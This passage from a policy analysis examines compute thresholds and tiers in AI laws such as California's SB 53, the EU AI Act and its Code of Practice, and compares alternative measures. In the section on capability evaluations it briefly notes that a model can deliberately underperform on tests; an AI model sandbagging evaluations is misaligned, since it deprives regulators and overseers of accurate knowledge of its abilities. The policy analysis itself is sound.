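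A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up with better methods, but it would then cover far more models. If methods improved tenfold a year, a 10^26 threshold set in 2023 would have to fall to 10^23 by late 2026, and hundreds of models had already passed 10^23 in 2025. Chips are also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, so an unchanged threshold gradually reaches smaller companies. They also thought regulators might have reason to raise the threshold, if they learned that models near it pose little risk or if society adapted to those models.

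### Raising capability with little counted compute

Developers can improve a model after the main training run, as DeepSeek did when it turned DeepSeek-V3 into DeepSeek-R1. The further training was mainly reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason at length before answering. It added about 6% to the compute and nearly seven points to the score. R1 scored higher than GPT-4.5, which came out a month later and, if the higher estimate is right, used about a hundred times as much compute.

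A reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers. Model A needs 7 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 500-token answer, by the rule of two operations per parameter per token. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it needs about a hundred times as much. None of this counts toward its training compute, so the model stays in the same tier. This kind of reasoning is also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year.

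Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cited an estimate that improvements after training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Heim and Koessler suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for this. They expected such methods to help large models at least as much as small ones, which would leave the ranking mostly unchanged. R1 and GPT-4.5 are a counterexample, though a limited one, because OpenAI had already used similar methods in its o1 model, which scored higher than both.

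The EU and the American states count the developer's own reinforcement learning, while Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, the initial run on a large body of data. They argued that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute and, in nearly all the cases they knew of, no more than 14%. That advice is now outdated. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If Model A's developer used another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would be just over 10^25 by the EU's count but still 6.3 × 10^24 by Heim and Koessler's.

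The compute behind a distilled model is harder to count. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The EU's count leaves out the teacher's training, but benchmark results could still put a student model in the upper tier, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Under the American laws, benchmark results can't move a model into the upper tier.

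Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so it barely changes a model's cumulative total. The retrained Model A in the biosafety section is an example. Hooker also pointed out that many products combine several models with search tools and other software. The whole system could be dangerous even if each model is well below the threshold.

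### Dangerous small models and harmless large ones

The best recent evidence of false negatives comes from hacking tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. The strongest open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer simulated attacks.

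DeepSeek V4 Pro also matched older closed systems in these tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Its estimated compute is about a tenth of the American threshold and only 3% below the EU threshold, so the true figure could be on either side of the EU one.

Small models have not caught up with the leaders. The US government's CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, and in October Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. New hacking skills therefore seem to appear first in the leading closed models and about half a year later in models that anyone can download. If the leading models are trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold lets officials see a new danger early, but it may not cover the downloadable models that later make the danger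 widespread.

There is less evidence on biology, and most of it dates from 2024. Hooker found mistakes in both directions under the 10^23 threshold that Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. Galactica-120B could work with biological sequences, but they were a minority of its training data, so only the general threshold of 10^26 applied. This is a loophole, although it doesn't prove that Galactica was dangerous.

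Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for specialized biology tools. These tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, and their abilities depend more on data quality. A threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers.

The clearest false positives are old or inefficient language models, such as GPT-4 today. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP also includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, although their compute is a guess. Video generators could help people spread fake footage, but they fit poorly in a tier whose duties center on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

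### Alternatives to a fixed compute threshold

**Capability evaluations** tracked risk better than compute did in Heim and Koessler's comparison of possible measures, but they were much easier to evade. A company can choose favorable tests, or a model can deliberately underperform. Small changes in wording can also alter the results, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Thorough testing takes experts and time, and it can begin only once the model exists.

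A moving threshold covers models near the current leader. Hooker proposed setting it at a percentile of the models released each year, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also suggested a dynamic threshold. The relative threshold in the British proposal is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. This threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 has 11 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, compared with more than 200 above 10^26 FLOP.

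Models would still leave the tier fairly soon without becoming any safer. The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, and Model B would be above it. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate Model B would drop out after about 11 months. By then people could probably download something just as capable, because open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by an average of four months in Epoch AI's index. That would make rules for Model B alone less useful, but it would also give more people access to whatever made the model dangerous.

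A threshold that moves with the largest training run also requires officials to know the size of that run, which its developer may keep secret. And a developer could lighten the duties on its older models by training a much larger one, which would raise the threshold.

Revenue is easy to check and hard to fake, but it has little to do with what a model can do. Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (Wu and Ho, 2026) found that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But in hacking tests, Chinese open-weight models are only about half a year behind the leading closed models.

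**Research spending** is a better guide to what a company may build next because it includes experiments that make training more efficient, which the compute total for the finished model mostly leaves out. But it misses companies that copy other companies' models cheaply. At the $3 per chip-hour used earlier, DeepSeek V4 Pro's training compute would cost about $20 million. DeepSeek must have spent far more than that on research overall, but a company that only distilled or fine-tuned someone else's model might not have. Accountants would also need a definition of AI research, and a company near the threshold could reclassify some of its research as ordinary product development.

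| Measure | False positives | False negatives | Cost of measuring | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Old or inefficient large models | Efficient, distilled or fine-tuned small models | Very low | Hard with a given method; easier through distillation |
| Capability evaluations | Models that do well on tests but give little practical help | Untested skills; models that underperform on purpose | High | Fairly easy |
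| Moving compute threshold | Large models with weak skills | Older models that are still dangerous; efficient small ones | Low if developers disclose their compute | Hard, but one very large run lifts the threshold |
| Revenue | Large companies with harmless models | Laboratories with little to sell; small companies that fine-tune | Very low | Hard if affiliates count |
| Research spending | Companies with expensive but narrow projects | Cheap imitators; small companies that fine-tune | Moderate | Moderate, through accounting choices |

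Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute first and capability tests second still looks better than any of these measures alone, but the compute threshold has to be low enough that efficient models are tested too. A law could reserve heavy duties for the developers of the largest models and require anyone who trains a model above 10^24 FLOP to run a short set of hacking and biology tests. A result that showed dangerous capabilities would move the model up a tier, much as a high benchmark score would have under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill. Model A's developer would have to run the tests, but someone who later retrained a downloaded copy would not.

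## How far did lawmakers borrow from developers' safety levels?

Lawmakers borrowed the written safety framework from AI developers, and California's legislature came close to acknowledging this in SB 53. There is much less evidence that they borrowed the graded levels. Laws and company policies are similar in many places, but that alone is weak evidence of borrowing. Better evidence would be a draft or official finding that cites company practice, a submission asking for a clause that later appears in the law, or nearly identical wording. The company policy would also have to predate the law.

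Anthropic published the first set of safety levels in September 2023. The European Parliament had already proposed compulsory risk assessments for foundation models that June, and the White House was already working on Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October. Spain proposed heavier duties on "very capable" models in October, so Anthropic's levels could have influenced that proposal, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

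Lawmakers and developers may also have taken the idea of requiring risk assessments before release from the same earlier work. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, recommended such assessments and had co-authors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Governments also influenced the companies. In its late 2024 policy post *The case for targeted regulation*, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had produced much of the work the company needed to meet voluntary commitments made to the White House and at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. CSIS describes the process as a "complex coevolution" between governments and companies.

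### Numbered levels

No enacted law has numbered danger levels like Anthropic's. The EU and the three American states each have two tiers. They most often use thresholds for training compute and revenue, which Anthropic does not use to define its levels. The clearest copy is an October 2023 proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It attached legal duties to levels it called ASL-2 and ASL-3, but no legislature enacted it.

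Among the legislative drafts, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill comes closest to developers' safety levels. It numbers its concern levels from Tier 1 upward. The table compares Anthropic's levels with the bill's definitions, most of which Mowshowitz quoted in his review.

| Level | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Center for AI Policy bill, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plainly nothing catastrophic | No capabilities "likely to pose major security risks" |
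| 2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | "A small chance of acquiring" a capability that could pose such risks |
| 3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Has such a capability, or is at or very near the frontier |
| 4 | To be defined before Anthropic trains a level 3 model | To be defined by the new agency within 12 months |

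The two scales rise similarly but are worded differently. At level 2, Anthropic describes what a model can already do, while the bill describes what it might become able to do. Anthropic's level 3 has no equivalent of the bill's frontier test. Biden's order had already listed dangers very similar to the bill's examples (bioweapons, cyberattacks and autonomous agents), so the examples don't show where the drafters got them.

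None of the definitions that Mowshowitz quoted mentions Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The Center for AI Policy wrote that its bill corresponded to one part of Gladstone AI's plan, whose tiers start from training compute. The drafters almost certainly knew about Anthropic's levels by March 2024, so some influence is plausible, but the only documented connection is with Gladstone.

### The written safety framework

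The evidence of borrowing is much stronger for the duty to write a safety framework. In SB 53's opening findings (AGORA's copy), the legislature noted that the major developers had already established such frameworks voluntarily as an "industry best practice". It made them compulsory because not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

SB 53's clause on thresholds is close to what Anthropic asked for in its late 2024 post, which proposed requiring companies to publish "RSP-like policies". The EU's Code of Practice has a similar clause in its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

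| Text | What the company must write down |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's request, 2024 | Its "capability thresholds" and the safeguards "triggered when a model reaches them" |
| SB 53, 2025 | How it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" and "applying mitigations" based on the results |
| EU Code, 2025 | The safeguards it would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached" |

SB 53 permits "multiple-tiered thresholds", so a company could use a scale like Anthropic's to comply, but it doesn't have to. The statute omits the most demanding part of Anthropic's 2023 policy, the promise to pause if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. California can enforce a pause commitment if a large developer's own framework includes one, but the developer can remove that commitment if it publicly justifies the change.

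The idea of a safety framework reached SB 53 indirectly. SB 1047 had already included a safety protocol requirement in 2024. In May that year, 16 AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit, and others joined later. CSIS lists publishing a safety framework among the commitments' measures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), names SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the governor's expert report as the bill's inspirations, but does not name any company's policy.

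The legislature copied several of SB 53's findings, almost word for word, from the principles that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The copied text includes the experts' recommendation that policymakers "leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices".

The legislature also changed some of the sentences it copied. The experts had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the main ways to increase transparency. The statute's version leaves out third-party evaluations. Another finding repeats the experts' case for greater transparency but drops the words "as part of a trust-but-verify approach". Legislators had by then removed the outside audits from the bill, so the findings match its remaining provisions.

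New York and Illinois borrowed the final wording of their laws mainly from California, although New York's original RAISE Act already required a written safety protocol.

### The Code's "systemic risk tiers"

Miller and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires testing and risk assessment but not a safety framework, which the Code suggests as the way to do both. Signatories to the Code must "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" for at least the four dangers it specifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do. Each signatory describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached.

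The developer must also define at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Suppose Model B can help a novice make a known pathogen but can't help an expert design a new one, and its developer treats these abilities as separate tiers. Model B has reached the first tier, so the developer needs safeguards for it now. The developer must also define the second tier, list the safeguards it would require, and give an estimated date.

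This closely resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped that promise in March 2025, four months before the Commission published the Code, and then took on much the same duty by signing the Code. The Code also keeps a version of the pause, since a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

The drafters could have copied these features from companies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies before the drafting began. The experts who chaired the work on the safety chapter wrote that several rounds of drafts had incorporated feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts. This shows that the companies took part, but not who suggested the tiers. Borrowing seems likely but unproven.

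Comparisons between the Code and company policies can't settle the question either. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches company practices to the Code's safety measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with the frameworks of five American and British developers. Three of the five framework versions it uses, from Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind, came out after the Code, so some of the overlap may come from companies adapting their policies to it.

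Companies choose their own tiers and must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. A signatory can still move a threshold by updating its framework, but it must record what changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. CSET's argument that deciding in advance prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release is therefore a little too strong.

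### What the developers asked for

Anthropic openly hoped that governments would copy its policy. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, its chief executive called such policies "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". A year later, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing before release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024).

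In July 2025, two months before SB 53 passed, Anthropic published a more detailed proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It would require the largest developers to publish a "Secure Development Framework", which Anthropic described as "akin to" its own policy, and a summary of their tests with each model. It would also make lying about compliance illegal. SB 53 has a counterpart to each of these provisions.

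But SB 53 differs from Anthropic's proposal on security and the revenue threshold. It requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights. CSIS compared nine schemes and found that only Anthropic's proposal had no security measures. Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, which an earlier version of SB 53 used before legislators raised it to $500 million.

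Anthropic's other example was $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The FRONTIER Act later used $1 billion over three years for its middle tier. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan had also suggested $1 billion a year. Since there were two such proposals and $1 billion is an obvious round number, the similarity is poor evidence that lawmakers borrowed from either.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined clause by clause. OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then displace state rules, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Those state laws were themselves partly modeled on developers' policies.

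The blueprint would also require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline. The blueprint probably did not shape the Great American AI Act draft, because Obernolte and Trahan released that draft the same week. The blueprint could have influenced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, but the overlap could equally have come from the state laws.

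Khan notes that eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed its tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic explained that it had supported the state disclosure laws but no longer thought transparency was enough. One critic nevertheless thought Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

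| Request | Developer | Result in American law by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for the most powerful models | OpenAI, 2023 | Not enacted |
| Mandatory testing before release | Anthropic, 2024 | Not enacted |
| Published safety frameworks | Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Enacted in California, New York and Illinois |
| A federal law that displaces state rules | OpenAI, 2026 | Bills only |
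| Government power to block unsafe releases | Anthropic, 2026 | Bills only |

Lawmakers have so far enacted the request that burdened the leading developers least. If companies dictated the rules, more of their requests would probably have passed, unless they made the more burdensome ones knowing that Congress was unlikely to act. The table can't show which explanation is right.

### Learning from practice or letting industry write the rules

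On a favorable reading, legislators found a practice that seemed useful and made it binding. Lawfare points out that SB 53 formalizes what a few developers were already doing and requires the others to follow. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes much of the law as codifying practices that major companies "already claim to follow". A company that broke its own policy used to face only some embarrassment, but a large developer that breaks its framework in California can now be fined up to $1 million.

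The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a related argument from Anthropic's letter supporting the bill. Anthropic warned that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want its rivals to bear costs it was already paying, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Critics see this history as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argued that state lawmakers consulted AI companies and wrote relatively weak laws as a result. Miller and colleagues wanted outside assessment so that companies would not be "marking their own homework".

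According to Khan's analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, a developer would write the framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to redact. An auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether the published report was complete. CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it was testing. Khan also warned that audits and evaluations could be a barrier to startups trying to enter the top tier, which would favor the companies already there.

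The best evidence of industry influence on SB 53 is what legislators removed. The Assembly committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed both the attorney general's power to change who was covered and the protections for contractors who report dangers. The registered opponents were mostly business and technology associations, while Anthropic supported the bill. The committee noted that the audits had been in line with the expert report, so the experts' advice doesn't explain why legislators dropped them.

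The industry did not get everything it wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for 60 days to correct violations before facing penalties, but the final law has no such grace period. They also objected to tiers based on company size, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too.

Copying a company's document is a weaker sign of regulatory capture than letting the company decide what the document must contain. The EU borrowed a similar framework but gave a regulator the power to challenge it. Illinois has since enacted the yearly audit requirement that California dropped.

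## What is gained and lost by fixing tiers in law?

Fixing tiers in law prevents a company from rewriting them shortly before an assessment, as Anthropic did with its own threshold for automated AI research. Legal tiers also cover companies that would never have adopted tiers voluntarily. But a rule that a company can't loosen is usually hard for officials to correct too, and AI methods improve much faster than legislatures amend statutes.

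### What legal tiers offer

Representative Obernolte promised that the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance. A compute threshold mostly provides them, because a developer can estimate its tier before training starts. But Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that training runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, and that a law has to settle whether the repeated work counts twice. Suppose a finished model needed 9 × 10^25 operations, but a crash forced the developer to repeat 2 × 10^25 of them. The model would exceed the American threshold only if the repeated work counted twice. If two states settled this differently, the same company would be a frontier developer in only one of them.

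Legislators can also change the rules while companies are preparing for them. New York switched its test for large developers from spending to revenue (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and Governor Hochul signed the change only nine months before the law was due to take effect.

A stronger argument for legislation is that it treats rivals equally. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice but still has to meet the duties in the AI Act. The American state laws treat rivals less equally, because they hold each large developer to a safety framework that it writes itself. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. A company with a strict, detailed framework therefore makes more promises that it could break than a rival with a vague one. Illinois can fine a company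 for breaking such a promise, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so the law could reward companies that promise less.

A bill from State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced New York's amendment, would have a state office set minimum standards for frameworks. It has been in committee since May, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would set federal minimums.

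Numerical thresholds are also easier to enforce than general standards. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A 55 mph speed limit is easier to follow and enforce than an order to "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. Similarly, a regulator can check a compute total against a company's records, whereas lawyers could argue for years about whether a model is "dangerous".

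Whether a company obeys also depends on the penalty. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. If Model B's developer released it without joining government testing, fines at that minimum rate would match the model's $440 million training cost in a little over 14 months. California's fines are far smaller.

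Thresholds spare small firms, at least at first, because training a model with 10^26 operations now costs about $210 million. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, the cost will fall to about $26 million in six years, which many more companies could afford. In California, the revenue test would still keep most of them out of the upper tier, so they would mainly have to publish a short report with each model and report serious incidents.

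A statute only partly limits a company's ability to loosen its own rules. A large developer in California can't change the legal thresholds, but it can change the capability thresholds in its own framework. A legislature can also loosen the law, as New York's did, but it has to do so in public, with a recorded vote, whereas a company needs only the approval of its own board or executives.

### The supercomputer rules

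*The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls a rule "misspecified" when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The closest precedent it gives for compute thresholds is American export controls on supercomputers.

In the early 1990s the United States wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Officials needed a measurable definition of "supercomputer" and chose speed, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 any machine above 195 MTOPS counted as one.

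Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold. Foreign manufacturers sold machines that American companies could not export, so American companies lost sales and the controls did not keep the technology from anyone. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three more times in 2000, to 20,000, 28,000 and 85,000. Over nine years the threshold had grown about 436-fold, doubling roughly once a year.

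By the late 1990s buyers could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. No MTOPS threshold could stop this, because each machine was legal to export. The government nevertheless kept using MTOPS, which by then had little to do with the purpose of the controls, for nearly seven years before switching to a different formula in 2006.

Officials had updated the threshold six times in about six years, far more often than anyone has updated an AI threshold. The controls still failed because speed per machine had become the wrong thing to measure. An AI regulator who can only replace 10^26 with another number would have the same problem if dangerous abilities came mainly from distillation or from letting a model reason for longer.

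The supercomputer threshold mostly had to go up, but an AI compute threshold is harder to keep accurate because cheaper computing and better training methods make it too broad and too narrow at the same time. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an early example of their combined effect. The cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

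Two other cases suggest that lawmakers are more likely to correct a definition that is too broad than one that is too narrow. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, with a definition so broad that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Legislators soon repealed and replaced it. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was too narrow. Congress expected digital tape recorders to dominate home music and required royalties on them, but excluded recordings on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover it, although the judges recognized that their ruling would make the law largely ineffective.

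Companies have lawyers and lobbyists and complain as soon as a rule covers too much, while the people whom an uncovered AI model might harm usually don't yet know they are at risk. Political pressure is therefore likely to raise AI thresholds, as it already has in France and Germany, even when better training methods are a reason to lower them.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a Harvard law journal article, disputes the common view that fast technological change calls for equally fast lawmaking. Its argument is a fair warning against regulating a technology before anyone understands it, as Congress did with digital tape. The argument is less useful once a threshold is in force, because a legislature that then does nothing leaves an outdated rule in place.

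### Staying just below a threshold

A company that goes slightly over a threshold can take on a set of new duties, so it may try to stay just under. French labor law, for example, adds many obligations when a firm reaches 50 employees. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in a 2016 paper that firms cluster just below that size. They estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would.

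Nobody has measured anything similar for AI models, and doing so would be difficult. France has enough firms for a cluster to show up clearly in the data, but only a few dozen models are near any compute threshold, and most estimates of their compute are rough. So the estimate that puts DeepSeek V4 Pro just under the EU threshold is no evidence of what DeepSeek intended.

Chip makers, however, have redesigned products to stay within a threshold. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 to comply and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, in China. Commerce banned those too in October 2023, a year after the first restrictions. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that if companies redesigned a chip around a threshold, she would control it "the very next day".

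A developer could avoid the EU's upper tier by giving up very little capability. Training a model of Model A's size on 25 trillion tokens would take 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Dropping 1.2 trillion tokens, or 5%, would keep it below the threshold. By the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the loss in capability would be 0.168 × ln(1.05), or about 0.008. Leading models gain 0.297 a year from better methods, so the loss would equal about ten days' progress. The developer might not even need to drop the tokens, because the Commission allows a 30% margin for error and the developer could choose an estimate below the threshold.

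The temptation to stay below a threshold depends on what the higher tier requires. Few companies would turn away customers to keep revenue under $500 million to avoid publishing a safety framework. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, a benchmark score of 80% could have stopped a training run for months, so a developer would have had much more reason to aim for 79%. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expected regulators to respond by auditing how companies train their models, which would take up both sides' time without making any model safer.

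### False assurance about lower tiers

Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 would give the public false confidence applies equally to SB 53, which he signed. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. A customer might assume that a company missing from the list makes only harmless models, when it may have too little revenue to qualify.

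A law that misses some dangerous models is still better than no law, unless it leads officials, investors or customers to take less care with the models it misses. There is no good evidence on how many people would make this mistake. California tries to reduce the problem by encouraging developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold, according to AGORA's text of SB 53. But it does not require these reports, and companies have little reason to report their own failures voluntarily.

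### Who may change each threshold

Existing laws and bills differ widely in who can change their thresholds. In the table, "either way" means a threshold can be raised or lowered.

| Scheme | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Either way, and it can add other indicators | When necessary |
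| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Secretary | Either way, and it can replace the whole definition | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Either way | Yearly advice, first due by 1 January 2027 |
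| New York RAISE Act | The legislature, advised by an office in the Department of Financial Services | Either way | Yearly reports from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature, advised by the state's emergency management agency | Either way | Yearly reports from 2029 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, with a board's approval | Either way for compute; inflation only for dollar amounts | Yearly from 2027 |
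| Center for AI Policy bill, 2024 | A new expert agency | Either way, but with a bias toward stricter rules | Yearly |

The FRONTIER Act's update clause contradicts itself. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary must set each threshold where it best covers the developers that pose a catastrophic risk and leaves out the others, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the Under Secretary may only raise it.

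California's first review is under way. The state accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department must match any definition in federal law as far as SB 53's purposes allow. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without displacing the state laws, a higher federal threshold could lead California to recommend raising its own.

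The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state office demand more information from large developers but gives it no way to bring in a company below the threshold.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill combines expert advice with democratic approval. The Energy Secretary would write a new definition, but it would take effect only through a joint resolution. Passing one is as hard as passing any other statute, since both houses must approve it and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

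An agency that can act on its own may still be slow. The European Commission has left its threshold at 10^25. The law requires a review of the select agent list every two years, but officials took more than four years over one. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality, although it still recommends them.

### Legal limits on American agencies

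Even a federal agency that wants to change a threshold faces delays. It normally has to publish a proposed rule, take and respond to public comments, publish a final rule, and then wait another 30 to 60 days for it to take effect. According to *Legal Considerations*, this takes from several months to several years, and a White House review of important rules typically adds several months. The FRONTIER Act would require the same procedure and at least 180 days before a new threshold took effect. If the rule took a year to write, the whole process would take about 18 months. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold, even if it fell only threefold a year.

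An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause". Commerce did so with its October 2023 chip rule, which took effect less than a week after the announcement.

Companies can then challenge the new threshold in court, and two recent changes in the law have improved their chances. The first came in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For decades, that doctrine had required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, and an agency's reading matters only as far as it persuades them.

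*Legal Considerations* illustrates the difference with a dispute about electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court upheld the department's definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today judges would be more likely to choose between the two definitions themselves.

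The same could happen with AI. Suppose Congress had copied the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. An agency might announce that 10^25 operations were now enough to match that performance. If the statute did not clearly authorize the agency to set a figure, the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could argue that the agency had no right to set one.

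Congress can avoid this by explicitly authorizing the agency to define the term and update the definition, but that authority may be too narrow. For example, an agency allowed to change a compute threshold might not be allowed to replace it with a capability test.

The second change is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, when it struck down a federal rule on power plant emissions. Under this doctrine, courts will not read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly granted that power.

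*Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Commerce Department update the "technical conditions" that define a frontier model. For ten years the department uses a compute threshold. Then a new kind of AI becomes highly capable with little compute, and the department adds a capability threshold to cover it. A skeptical court might decide that Congress never clearly approved so large an expansion. Under that reasoning, courts would be most likely to block an update when the technology had changed the most.

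Congress could respond by giving the agency very broad power, but a court could then strike down the statute, because the Constitution does not allow Congress to hand its lawmaking power to an agency. In practice, courts have required only that a statute give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground just twice, both times in 1935. Some justices may want a stricter test, and the FRONTIER Act's list of factors for setting thresholds would probably help it meet one.

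These doctrines limit federal agencies, so they do not affect the European Commission, which has a clear legal power to amend its threshold.

### Designs that could reduce the losses

Congress could write the duties into a statute and let an agency set the thresholds by regulation. This would be the most direct way to keep the thresholds up to date, provided the agency could raise or lower them and replace the measure they use. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that judges know what the threshold is for, but acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well purpose clauses work. Delegation would not help if the agency was unwilling to act, and a broad power would invite the lawsuits described above.

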